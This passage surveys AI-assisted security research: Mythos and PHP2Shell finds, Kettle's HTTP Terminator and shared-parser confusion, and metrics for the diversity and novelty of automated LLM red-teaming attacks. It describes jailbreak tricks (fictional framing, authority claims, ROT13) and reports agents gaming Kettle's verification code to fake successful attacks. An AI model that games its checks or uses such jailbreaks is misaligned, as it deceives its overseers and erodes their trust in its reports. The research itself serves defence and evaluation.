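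Anthropic also ran the model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these by May 22, 2026, and judged 90.8 percent to be real. The figures come from Echo, a software security vendor, which warns that the reviewed candidates were probably better than average. The model was less reliable at rating severity. It rated eight of the 27 flaws with CVEs as critical, but only one of those eight was also rated critical in independent scoring.

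### The PHP and Java flaws of late 2026

In October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that an attacker could use to take control of a web server without a password. PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that researchers found the flaws partly with an OpenAI model.

*Picking apart PHP2Shell* (AndrewMohawk, 2026) explains how the flaws work. In the first, PHP marks a slot in an internal array as in use before it has finished filling it. If the request reaches its memory limit at that moment, PHP stops and cleans up, and the clean-up code treats whatever bytes are in the slot as a real value. In the second, a long-running PHP process keeps a memory address from a request that has ended. A later request can put data at that address, and PHP then treats the data as its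 own.

The first mechanism was 22 years old. In 2004 Stefan Esser had shown that an attacker could take over a server by making PHP reach its memory limit while it was still setting up an array. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* gives the rest of the history, as told by the security company that worked on the flaws with OpenAI and Wiz:

- In 2020 a user reported that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. Not much came of the report.
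- In 2024 an audit by OSTIF and Quarkslab came across the same problem. Nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, so it wasn't fixed.
- In the summer of 2026 Calif's researchers started an AI-assisted audit and, in their words, asked "the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings". Within a few days they had a way to attack WordPress. They then went looking for "better variants" and found two more that led to reliable attacks.

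People had encountered the underlying fault twice without recognizing what it could do, much as Miller's group had with csh. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that the maintainers had known about the fault. News reports described the flaws as undetected for more than a decade, but this was true only of the attacks.

The first PHP flaw is best graded as a variant of Esser's because, although it got past two decades of fixes, a rule that PHP must never clean up half-built data would stop both. The second flaw is the use of memory after its owner has released it, a kind of bug programmers have long known about. People chose PHP as the target, and Calif took the mechanism to look for from Esser's old work. The model, provided through OpenAI's programme, helped find places in a large body of code where an interruption would do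 damage.

In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw in which an interruption at the wrong moment, this time while PHP is overwriting a user's session, can let an attacker run code. It looks like one more variant. Calif had also used AI that spring to find a different PHP bug, in `unserialize()`, a function that rebuilds stored data and that Ryan A. (2026) calls "a literal vulnerability factory". That bug was another use of freed memory.

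The Java flaws are harder to classify. Calif found them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, and Oracle released a critical update in November. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) covers how widely banks, airlines and hospitals use Java but doesn't explain how the flaws work, so they can't count as evidence for or against new classes.

### Counting AI finds by type

The most prominent figures come from Google's threat analysts. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the types of vulnerability found, as well as the pace of discovery. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the vulnerabilities Google thinks AI discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent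 of the others. Google rated 39 percent of the vulnerabilities it attributes to AI as low-risk, compared with 69 percent of the others.

These "types" classify flaws by their consequences. A buffer overflow, a command injection and the PHP flaws can all lead to remote code execution, so the figures don't show whether any mechanism was new.

*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), from the vulnerability-tracking vendor Securin, sorts vulnerabilities by mechanism. It compares 186 found by AI with all 40,323 published in 2026 by the time of the analysis. Memory corruption made up half or more of the AI finds but less than a fifth of the full set. Injection flaws, in which a program treats outside text as commands, made up about 4 percent of the AI finds and at least a fifth of the full set. AI evidently finds a different mix of flaws from everyone else, but they belong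 to classes that were already known.

### Why the counts lean towards known types

Part of that lean comes from the oracles. An AI agent can easily confirm memory corruption by running the code, and failures that are easier to confirm are more likely to reach a published list. Models, including those used by criminals, can also find failures that don't cause a crash. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploited flaw was a logic error.

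Requiring a working exploit filters the results further. Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate partly to its skill at writing exploits, which show that a flaw is real. The requirement saves maintainers a great deal of work, but it also favours failures that somebody already knows how to exploit. The PHP fault stayed unfixed after the 2024 audit because no exploit had shown it was real, and failures of a new class would often go unfixed for the same reason.

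The choice of targets also matters. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google attributes its figures to researchers pointing AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly. Much of that infrastructure is written in C and C++, where memory errors are common. The full list of CVEs includes many flaws in website plugins, where injection is common. Securin's comparison probably reflects this difference at least as much as it reflects how AI searches.

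A CVE record usually gets a weakness type from CWE, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of known kinds of mistake. If nothing fits, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database can only mark the record as "other" or as lacking information. The catalogue grows slowly. MITRE added a general entry for transient-execution leaks in February 2024, six years after Spectre became public. CVE records also have no standard tag for AI discovery, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE at all.

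### Severe flaws in old classes

A defender could object that this grading matters little, because an old class of bug can compromise a server just as badly as a new one. The age of the class is close to irrelevant for deciding what to patch first. Wiz's researchers rank the PHP flaws among the most severe "arguably in software history", though neither belongs to a new class. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure.

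Vendors disagree about whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous on average. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the vendor VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counts 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 found with AI assistance, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. Securin counts four exploited flaws out of 185, about four times its rate for all vulnerabilities. With so few exploited flaws on either list, the difference could easily come from how each company chose its cases.

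The grading does matter for deciding how far to trust a clean result, because a new class casts doubt on software that had passed earlier searches. But the counts come from a catalogue of known classes, so they can't show new ones. If nobody knew about format strings and a fuzzer produced the csh crash today, OSS-Fuzz would label it a bad memory access, like thousands of others. The absence of new classes from Securin's figures is therefore very weak evidence that AI hasn't found any.

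Maintainers' reports are better evidence, because a developer normally has to understand a bug's cause to fix it and would notice one that resisted every familiar remedy. Mozilla's engineers went through that process and reported nothing entirely new. But a label alone can't show whether a bug belongs to a new class, and most of the recent finds have had little more than a label. When Echo compiled its figures, no one outside Anthropic had yet reviewed 21,119 of Mythos Preview's 23,019 candidates.

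## Field searches for unknown classes of web attack

Website scanners are also biased towards known types of flaw. A typical scanner sends inputs copied from known attacks and checks the replies for known signs of success, so it can't detect a kind of attack that nobody has described. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which makes the web-testing program Burp Suite, has twice built a search meant to overcome this limit and run it on thousands of live sites, both times without access to the sites' code.

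### Probing for odd behaviour

Kettle's first search, in 2016, was for injection flaws. His main example in *Backslash Powered Scanning* is server-side template injection, an attack class he had introduced himself. Many sites build their pages from templates with gaps for the visitor's details. If a site puts the visitor's text into the template itself rather than into a gap, the software that fills in the template may run that text as code. The csh printing bug was a similar mistake. A conventional scanner needs a separate test for each template language, and Wikipedia alone listed nearly 100 such languages.

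Before Kettle published his work on template injection, a client complained that Burp Suite had raised a false alarm about a different, less serious flaw. Kettle looked at the site and found template injection. The scanner had triggered a new class of failure but reported it as the less serious flaw.

Human testers avoid this problem by trying something harmless and following up anything odd. Kettle automated the approach with pairs of probes. The scanner first sends random letters and digits to record the site's normal response, then sends text containing a quotation mark. A different response might mean that the software behind the site treats the mark as special, or just that the site rejects quotation marks. The scanner therefore also sends the mark with a backslash in front, which tells many programming languages to treat it as ordinary text. If the normal response comes back, the site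 is probably passing visitors' text to some interpreter without making it safe first, and the scanner can detect this without knowing which interpreter it is.

This is a form of metamorphic testing, since it checks a relation between runs. Deciding when two responses really differ was hard, because web pages contain timestamps, one-time codes and other text that changes on every visit. Kettle's earlier attempt to model the changing parts of each page had so many problems that he didn't release it. The 2016 scanner instead compares features such as the word count and the page structure, and uses only those that stay the same when it repeats a probe. It also varies the order of the probes, in case a site alternates between two pages.

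The scanner sorts inputs into three categories. "Boring" inputs show nothing unusual, and "vulnerable" ones have a specific known flaw. "Interesting" inputs respond to some of the probe pairs in a way the scanner can't identify, so an unknown class of flaw would show up in this category.

### What the 2016 scan found

Kettle ran the scanner on every site he could find with a bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws) that didn't forbid automated testing. By his count this came to a couple of thousand domains. The paper describes selected results, some of them from other work:

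- One site passed the browser's description of itself to a database as part of a command.
- Another site, which testers had already examined numerous times, ran part of the web address as PHP code. It removed round brackets from the address, which defeats the usual test for this flaw.
- A search function inserted visitors' text into a structured query without making it safe, so a visitor could change the query.
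- Quite a few sites let visitors alter a text-matching pattern, which is usually a minor problem.

These are all instances of injection. The scanner could find them without a test for each exact form, but anyone who understood injection would have recognised them.

Many of the interesting results were false leads. On Google's code search site, the scanner replaced the function name "sprintf" with the made-up "sprintg" and got a noticeably different page. The pages differed because "sprintf" appears in far more code, though the difference looked like evidence that the site was running the function. Firewalls that rewrite visitors' input produced similar false leads. Kettle could often add another probe to recognise a false lead the next time.

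Kettle never learned why the PHP site was running its own address as code. He warns that some signals could take "untold hours of investigation to classify", but he doesn't report how many inputs the scanner marked as interesting or how many of those he resolved. Without those counts, the scan doesn't show how often odd behaviour leads to a new class of attack, and an unexplained result could have belonged to one.

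None of the results in the paper became a recognised class. Kettle's later biographies support this. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) credits him with several attack techniques, including template injection and web cache poisoning, but doesn't trace any of them to this scanner. Black Hat's conference biography, *James Kettle*, lists the scanner among his tools.

Kettle's strongest claim for the method is that it could have found template injection before anyone knew about the class. This is plausible because the backslash test doesn't depend on any particular template language. But he designed the test by generalizing a working template attack step by step, so he already knew about the class. Even if he had designed it without that knowledge, the scanner would only have marked the input as interesting, and a person would still have had to work out why.

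### Request smuggling

Kettle's second search concerned HTTP request smuggling, also called an HTTP desync attack. Many websites have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and forwards them to a back-end server, often over one shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol that is still common between servers, requests arrive in a continuous stream, and each server has to determine where one ends and the next begins. If the back-end places the end of an attacker's request earlier than the front-end does, it treats the leftover text as the start of the next request, which may be another visitor's. The attacker can use this to change what that visitor's request does. In a more damaging form, the servers match responses to the wrong visitors, and the attacker receives other people's responses, sometimes with their login credentials.

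Researchers described request smuggling in 2005, and Kettle revived interest in it in 2019. *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Kettle, 2025) argued that six years of attempted fixes had hidden the problem without solving it. Kettle recommends using HTTP/2 or a later version between servers, because these versions mark each message's boundaries clearly.

Kettle calls some new forms of request smuggling new "classes" of desync. On the three-step scale they are variants, because they bypass earlier fixes but the remedy he proposes would stop them.

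### The four stages of HTTP Terminator

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes HTTP Terminator, a system Kettle built with four stages modelled on his own way of working. He chose request smuggling partly because he expected people to question whether an AI system's discoveries were original, and he was best qualified to judge originality in that subject.

The first stage produces ideas. When Kettle simply asked a language model for new techniques, the results were rarely new and even more rarely workable. Many looked copied from his own papers. The best were old ideas obscure enough for a newcomer to mistake for new ones, which he considers a hazard for anyone using AI to explore an unfamiliar subject.

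He got better results by giving the model a very short passage as inspiration each time. The system split 138 technical specifications for the web and email into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. For each fragment, the model wrote one to five requests that might confuse a server. Removing duplicates left 30,000 candidate techniques.

The second stage tests the candidates on live sites. Kettle used 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised testing through bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure programmes, and kept the traffic to each domain below one request a second. The system could also alter candidates at random and combine them, which gave it more than a billion techniques to try on each site if it ran for long enough.

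To test a candidate, the system picks an ordinary request that always gets the same response from a site. It then sends the candidate over one connection and the ordinary request over another. If the response to the ordinary request changes, the candidate has probably interfered with it. The check flags any change in the response, so it can detect kinds of contamination that nobody knows about. Further tests then check whether the result fits a known kind of desync.

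This stage confirmed about 700 vulnerable targets, or 2.3 percent of the sites. The most productive technique came from a sentence in an old specification about an exception for one type of response. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to it. The model's first, more original version of the technique didn't work anywhere. A simpler version exposed more than 200 sites, including an American bank's, and worked on several server programs.

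In the third stage, AI agents try to prove that a flaw has a real impact by using it to obtain a response meant for someone else. At first the agents often mistook normal server behaviour for a successful attack, so Kettle moved the final decision into ordinary code that they couldn't edit. The agents then found ways around that code, such as describing the stolen response in terms that matched the attacker's own response. He added checks to block these tricks, and eventually the system produced no false positives. Live testing still carried risks, and while proving one flaw, the system accidentally obtained a working access key that belonged to a bank.

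Agents also proposed 16 ways to make this kind of attack more reliable. The system tested them all on its vulnerable targets, and one worked. That technique was new to Kettle, but it is a more reliable way to exploit a known class of failure, not a new class.

In the fourth stage, which Kettle calls the cascade, the researcher uses each discovery as a starting point for others. Kettle asks how to detect similar behaviour elsewhere and whether its cause makes other attacks possible. He thinks researchers add the most at this stage.

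The cascade also exposed a bug in Kettle's test code. Kettle noticed that a server at Meta handled one kind of request strangely and told two collaborators, who used the idea to break into another organisation's login server. He then wondered why HTTP Terminator hadn't already found that server. The bug had been corrupting every request of this kind, including many that the system had invented months earlier. After he fixed it, these requests produced many results. Like the fuzzers that missed the signature overflow in Mozilla's library, the search had seemed to cover an area that its test code kept it from reaching.

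### The rediscovery test

Before building the idea stage, Kettle tested whether a language model could come up with a technique that he had invented but never published. The technique, which he calls the protocol ruler, detects whether a front-end server changes a request before passing it to the back-end server. Most servers reject a request if one of its headers, the lines of information at the top, is too long. If the front-end replaces a few characters with a longer sequence, the header reaches the back-end's limit sooner. A tester can calculate how much text the front-end added by finding the exact length at which the back-end starts rejecting requests.

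| What the model received | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A general question about detecting changes | The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | 0% |
| A narrower question that ruled out one common answer | The same | 5% |
| A related technique as inspiration | The same | 0% |
| A related technique as inspiration | Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The related technique detects whether a server tries to contact a given address by comparing response times for a name of the maximum permitted length and one that is slightly too long. It gave Kettle the idea of using a length limit as a measuring tool, which led to the ruler. The older models repeatedly focused on the timing instead.

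Kettle calls this anchoring, and concludes that every extra sentence in a prompt can pull a model towards ideas it already contains. He therefore kept the fragments short and left the usual names for request smuggling out of the instructions. Short fragments still anchor the model, but 15,000 different ones pull it in different directions. The search still favours techniques that a specification might suggest.

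The evidence that the related technique made the older models worse is weak, because the paper gives only percentages and not the number of attempts. In 20 attempts, for example, a model with a true success rate of 5 percent would have about a 36 percent chance of failing every time, so the fall from 5 percent to zero could easily be chance. The rise to 30 percent is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that newer models are better at finding the useful part of an example.

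Even the 30 percent figure was achieved under favourable conditions. Kettle chose the question, supplied the example that had worked for him, and could recognise the right answer because he already knew it. In a search for something unknown, nobody has a known answer to compare against, so each idea has to be tested in a way similar to HTTP Terminator's second stage.

### Response forking

Kettle found response forking, the stranger of his two candidates for a new class, through a series of accidents. A bug in the test code garbled one of the system's requests, which made an investment website leak part of its memory. The leak also randomly changed the response's status code, so the check recorded it as one request interfering with another.

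Kettle realised that the system was probably causing many dangerous behaviours and ignoring any that didn't look like a desync. He added a detector for responses that mixed text with binary data, hoping to catch more memory leaks. It caught some, and on one site it also flagged an unfamiliar block of data after the end of a normal response. He investigated by hand and found that the server had answered a single request with two different responses, and the block was the second.

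In principle, an extra response could put the whole queue out of step and send visitors each other's pages. Ordinary request smuggling does this by making two servers interpret a request's length differently. Response forking doesn't require this, so Kettle describes it as effectively a new class of desync. But he couldn't exploit it on the site where he found it and hasn't shown a harmful case elsewhere.

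The grade depends on how broadly one defines the mechanism. If request smuggling means that servers disagree about a request's length, response forking is separate, because making the servers agree wouldn't prevent it. If the underlying fault is that HTTP/1.1 matches responses to requests by their order, response forking is a variant of request smuggling. HTTP/2 labels each response with the request it answers, so switching to it, Kettle's usual remedy, should stop both.

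While looking for an exploitable case, Kettle added more detectors and found another desync, a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server that the developers have fixed. The model had deviated from its instructions and written a different type of attack, which a random alteration turned into a working request.

### Shared-parser confusion

The response-forking discovery depended on Kettle investigating by hand, so he tried to automate more of the follow-up. For each finding, the system gave a language model the evidence and the original fragment, then prompted it to propose explanations and assess whether any had wider security consequences. The model made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. It also suggested new desync techniques, which the system tested automatically with only minor results. Kettle himself reviewed its ideas for other kinds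 of attack.

He had added the second kind of output as an afterthought, and it produced the discovery he values most. When the model analysed the technique that had exposed more than 200 sites, its output included the observation that the relevant rule "was written for responses" and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests. Some attempts also produced the broader hypothesis that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request".

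Kettle realised that if a server parses requests and responses with the same code, an attacker can send it requests that use features designed for responses. This would also explain behaviour that had puzzled him before, such as servers acting on an instruction to set a cookie when it arrives in a request, although only responses should contain one. He named this shared-parser confusion and presented it as an attack class that applies to many different servers and extends well beyond request smuggling.

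Kettle writes that neither he nor the system would have made this discovery alone. He chose the subject, the sites and the check. The system found a technique that worked, explained why and suggested, though not consistently, that the cause was general. Kettle judged which of the model's ideas mattered and connected this one to his earlier observations. The system did more than his 2016 scanner, which could only mark an input as interesting and leave the explanation to him.

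The closest earlier work Kettle found was a set of attacks on the Apache web server, published by the researcher Orange Tsai in 2024. In one, an attacker uses a response header for redirects to make Apache send requests on the attacker's behalf. Kettle considers the overlap partial, arguing that Tsai focused on Apache and didn't generalize the idea into a class of attack on different servers.

The model's two other notable ideas were weaker. One concerns servers that copy part of a request into the first line of the response without checking it, and the other concerns caches that might store a fragment of a page as if it were the whole page. Both look like variants of known attacks (injection and cache poisoning), and Kettle describes their impact as hypothetical.

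### Judging the novelty claim

PortSwigger's summary of the research calls shared-parser confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". This is arguably right, because the mechanism is specific and a server could defend against the whole class by refusing to apply rules for responses to anything in a request. Using HTTP/2 between servers would not stop a server from acting on a cookie instruction in a request.

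But all the attacks Kettle has demonstrated desynchronise servers, and HTTP/2 would stop them. On the three-step scale they are variants of request smuggling, while the broader idea is a strong candidate for a new class. A harmful attack that used some other response feature and still worked over HTTP/2 would remove most of the doubt about whether the idea is a new class. Kettle expects many more attacks to follow from it.

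He also judged his own discovery. His expertise makes him unusually good at spotting an old desync technique in new wording, and he set useful standards. He counted a technique as more than a research lead only if it worked on a live third-party site, and he treated success on several different servers as a sign that it was more than a single programming mistake. But shared-parser confusion extends beyond his speciality, and there his evidence of novelty is mainly a search for earlier publications. His employer, PortSwigger, also has a commercial interest. According to the company's own account, *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), the work helped shape Burp AT, its AI testing product.

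Outside reactions have been favourable but brief. Wilson's *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) concludes that AI can do novel security research, though not from a single prompt. Wilson interviewed Kettle for the security podcast Risky Business, which had already run *Sponsored* (Wilson, 2026), a PortSwigger-sponsored interview about the same research. *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), from PentesterLab, which teaches web security, calls the HTTP results "good" and the method the bigger lesson, but doesn't discuss whether shared-parser confusion is a new class.

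PentesterLab describes a similar experience at the security company elttam, whose researchers found six ways to run code on Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Language models helped them much more with exploring variants, once a person had picked a promising direction, than with finding the subtle bugs on their own.

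## Measuring the diversity and novelty of failures found in AI systems

Kettle judged whether shared-parser confusion was new by searching earlier publications and working out what would prevent it, which took an expert's time for a single idea. An automated red-teaming run can produce thousands of successful attacks on a language model, too many to check this way, so researchers usually summarise them with a score.

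Papers often conflate three things that such scores might measure: how much the attacks in a batch differ from one another, how much they differ from already known attacks, and whether they work for different reasons. A hundred jailbreaks copied from a hundred web forums may be very varied, but none of them is new. If a batch instead contains a hundred rewordings of a trick nobody had seen before, every attack is new, but together they amount to one discovery. Only the third measure bears directly on whether a search has found a new failure class, and it is the hardest to quantify.

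### Shared wording

Self-BLEU is one of the older measures of variety. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in some reference texts:

BLEU(*x*, *R*) = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

Here *p*ₖ is the share of *k*-word sequences in text *x* that also occur in the references *R*. The full formula has a further factor that penalises short texts. Self-BLEU scores each of the *n* texts in a batch against all the others and takes the average:

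Self-BLEU = (1/*n*) Σ BLEU(*xᵢ*, all the other texts)

A low value means the texts share little wording. "Tell me how to pick a lock" and "Tell me how to bake a cake" share five of seven words, three of six two-word sequences, two of five three-word sequences and one of four four-word sequences, which gives a score of 0.43. "Explain lockpicking step by step" asks for the same thing as the first request but shares no words with it, so that pair scores 0.

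*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared several kinds of diversity measure with human judgement. Measures based on word sequences did poorly at detecting differences in content. Measures based on neural networks did better, but people were substantially better than any automatic measure. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), the accuracy of wording-based measures fell below 40 percent in some cases when the sentences were of low quality, while content-based measures stayed accurate. That drop in accuracy is a concern for red-teaming, where attackers misspell and garble text on purpose. Neither study used attacks, so they don't show how well any score matches human labels of attack mechanisms.

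### Distance between embeddings

A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean embedding distance of a batch is the average over all pairs:

mean distance = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*)), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

Here *eᵢ* is the embedding of text *i*, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

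In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures, including mean distance, the most common. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how unrelated the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Several measures did better than mean distance, which the researchers advise against using. Graph entropy, calculated from a network linking the texts, did best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score as the next choice. Results also depended on the embedding model. But the correct rankings in this benchmark are based on topics, so a measure that does well can distinguish subjects, though not necessarily ways of getting past a model's refusals.

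Attack length can distort the distance too. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and had it write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, before and after training. By the final check, the mean distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 61 to 63 percent of its original value in all three runs. But the trained attackers also wrote longer prompts, and long prompts tend to have closer embeddings. Even before training, the mean distance was about 0.25 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 for the longest. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the distance after training was 68 to 72 percent of the original. This was still a loss of variety, but the confidence intervals now included losses of less than a quarter, the threshold Tava had chosen.

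The same experiment suggests that distance is a poor indicator of the mix of strategies. Two runs ended with almost the same spread, 64 and 62 percent of the original, but hypothetical or fictional framing was used in 79 percent of the successful attacks in one run and 32 percent in the other. Three other strategies made up most of the rest in the second run. This comparison is rough, because the strategy labels came from a separate set of attacks and a program assigned them by embedding similarity. Tava collected no human strategy labels.

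### Clusters and archive cells

Diversity can also be measured by counting groups of similar attacks, which seems more direct than averaging distances. A simple method links any two attacks closer than some threshold and counts the resulting groups. The count depends heavily on how the researcher forms the groups. Shelar and Desell grouped the same 3,139 prompts using two similarity measures and two grouping rules, all at a threshold of 0.10. The four combinations produced 356, 167, 463 and 10 groups, excluding ungrouped prompts.

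In the setup with 10 groups, 96 percent of the grouped prompts fell into one group, because chains of similar prompts had joined unrelated topics. In another setup, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 reduced the number of groups from 356 to five. A paper could report any of these group counts as its number of distinct attacks.

Methods that use a MAP-Elites archive often report coverage instead:

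coverage = filled cells / all cells

Mitra's search filled 36 of 216 cells, or 16.7 percent. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a grid of 154 cells, combining 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles. They argue that prompts with very different wording or embeddings can still be the same attack. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, their method uses judge models to label each prompt after writing it. It filled 96 to 98 percent of the cells on three target models, compared with 74 to 80 percent for the best earlier method of training attackers.

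A model had labeled the attack styles, so Wang and colleagues had a second judge, which they hadn't used in training, relabel them. The sum of the harmfulness scores across the grid fell by 2 to 10 percent, but their method still came first, so its lead doesn't depend on how one judge labels attacks. The lead is less surprising, though, because training rewarded the attackers for hitting particular cells of the same grid.

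A search can reach high coverage without finding many working attacks, because a cell counts as filled even if its best prompt does little harm. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the roughly 151 filled cells had an average harmfulness score of about 0.62 out of 1. The style judge can also assign only the 11 listed styles, so it would label an attack in a new style as one of those. Several styles may exploit the same weakness. For example, slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects have separate columns, but all three might work because a model's safety training used mostly standard English.

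*ASPIRE* (2026) counts labels without a grid of stored attacks. It labels each confirmed prompt injection by method, by where the attacker placed the text, and by consequence. If a share *pₖ* of the injections has label *k*, the chance that two randomly chosen injections have different labels is 1 − Σ *pₖ*². Method labels probably reflect the mechanism of a failure more closely than text distance does, but they depend on which categories someone chose to list.

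The same method can score as diverse on one reasonable measure and repetitive on another. Rainbow Teaming is designed to produce varied attacks, but *OpenRT* (2026) gave it a diversity score below 0.001 because its prompts for different requests were nearly identical. The prompts within its grid can still vary, which this score doesn't measure. *OpenRT* also found that more diverse attacks aren't always more successful. The Mousetrap attack succeeded 97.5 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, while the more varied TreeAttack succeeded 11 percent of the time.

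### The Vendi score and two tricks

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed an idea from ecology, the effective number of species. The researcher first chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities of all pairs among *n* items form an *n* × *n* table, or matrix, *K*. If *λ*₁, …, *λₙ* are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, then:

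Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

For a valid similarity function, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is an ordinary entropy. The score ranges from 1, when all the items are the same, to *n*, when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a search finds 100 successful jailbreaks. Fifty put a harmful request inside a short story, and in the other fifty the user claims official permission. Each prompt covers a different subject in different words, and every pair has a text similarity of 0.3. The mean text distance is 0.7, so the set looks varied. If *K* is the similarity matrix, *K*/100 has one eigenvalue of 0.307 and 99 of 0.007, which gives a Vendi score of about 45.

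Now suppose someone sorts the attacks by mechanism and sets the similarity to 1 for two attacks that use the same trick and 0 otherwise. The matrix consists of two 50 × 50 blocks of ones, with zeros everywhere else. Each block contributes one eigenvalue of 50, and the rest are zero. Dividing the eigenvalues by 100 gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy is ln 2 and the Vendi score is 2.

| Similarity based on | Mean distance | Vendi score |
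|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.70 | about 45 |
| Mechanism | 0.51 | 2 |

The formula is the same in both rows. All the useful information came from the person who sorted the attacks, because the Vendi score can't detect that there are two tricks. Given good labels, though, it is easier to interpret than mean distance, which Friedman and Dieng criticise for becoming less sensitive as variety grows. If the 100 attacks were split equally among 20 tricks instead of ten, the mean mechanism distance would rise only from 0.91 to 0.96, while the Vendi score would double from 10 to 20.

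The score also depends on how evenly the attacks are divided between the two tricks. If 90 attacks used one trick and ten used the other, the score would be 1.38. If only one of the 100 attacks used the second trick, the score would be 1.06, even if that attack were the first example of a new failure class. A list of mechanisms would be more useful for discovering new classes.

### Distance from known attacks

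A novelty score compares finds with earlier attacks instead of with one another. A simple version is the distance to the nearest known attack:

novelty(*x*) = the smallest *d*(*x*, *k*) over all known attacks *k*

The set of known attacks can consist of only the search's own seeds. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), for example, measures each prompt's distance from its seed and from the nearest other attack.

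*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) scores novelty by distance from both the seeds and patterns in public benchmarks. Experts also rated each confirmed vulnerability from 1 to 10 for how uncommon or undocumented it was. The search found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers counted 12 as novel attack patterns. When they dropped the requirement that prompts differ from one another, the total fell to 39 and the number of novel patterns to 6.

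Those 12 patterns may be new in form, but there is only weak evidence that any of them is a new class. All 47 vulnerabilities belong to six categories that the researchers chose beforehand, such as reward hacking and data exfiltration. In one of the paper's case studies, prompts that claimed authority and a harmless research purpose led the model to invent realistic personal data. Rainbow Teaming's successors already included claiming authority among their attack styles.

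Distance from public data can't prove that an idea is new. An old trick worded unusually, or written in a language the benchmark doesn't cover, can be far from every public example. Companies also keep many attacks private, and some published ideas are so obscure that almost nobody remembers them, as Kettle found with his language model's suggestions.

An attack can be new even if it is a short distance from known attacks. The string that crashed csh looked like thousands of other random strings, and only its effect on the printing function was unusual. Distance is more useful for deciding which attacks a person should read first than for judging whether they are new.

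Experts can consider causes as well as wording, but they know only part of the earlier work and may disagree about where one class ends. Su and colleagues note that human judgements of diversity are expensive, practical only for small sets of texts, and can be influenced by text quality. A model judge can label far more attacks, but such judges already make errors about harm, and a judge that uses a fixed list of styles can't identify a style missing from the list.

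### Whether an attack works on other models

Transfer tests compare attacks by their effects. A researcher takes attacks found on one model and tries them on others. If story-based attacks found on model A also work on B but not on C, while encoded attacks found on A also work on C but not on B, the two kinds of attack probably exploit different weaknesses.

Most published transfer tests aim only to show that attacks are useful beyond the model on which the search ran. Wang and colleagues tried prompts written for Gemma-2-9B on five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. Their prompts still had the best combination of coverage and harmfulness among the methods compared. This is good evidence that the attacks weren't tailored to one model, but it doesn't show how many mechanisms the attacks use.

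Two unrelated tricks can both work on every model tested, which makes them hard to tell apart by their results. For example, Devstral-small-2 complied under all six of Mitra's strategies, so its results can't help distinguish them. One trick can also look like several if versions of it work on different models. A model that can't decode ROT13 won't follow instructions written in it, so an encoded attack may fail on a weak model for reasons unrelated to the model's defences. Small changes in wording can also make one trick look like several. Mitra found ROT13 among the best attacks on several models and suggested that disguised text may transfer better than personas or claims of authority, but cautions that this was an observation and not a controlled transfer experiment.

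### Training against one set and testing another

The closest test to this definition of a failure class is to defend a model against one set of attacks and then try another. Suppose set B succeeds at rate *s* on the original model and at rate *s*′ after developers train the model to resist set A. The protection that training on A gives against B is:

protection = 1 − *s*′/*s*

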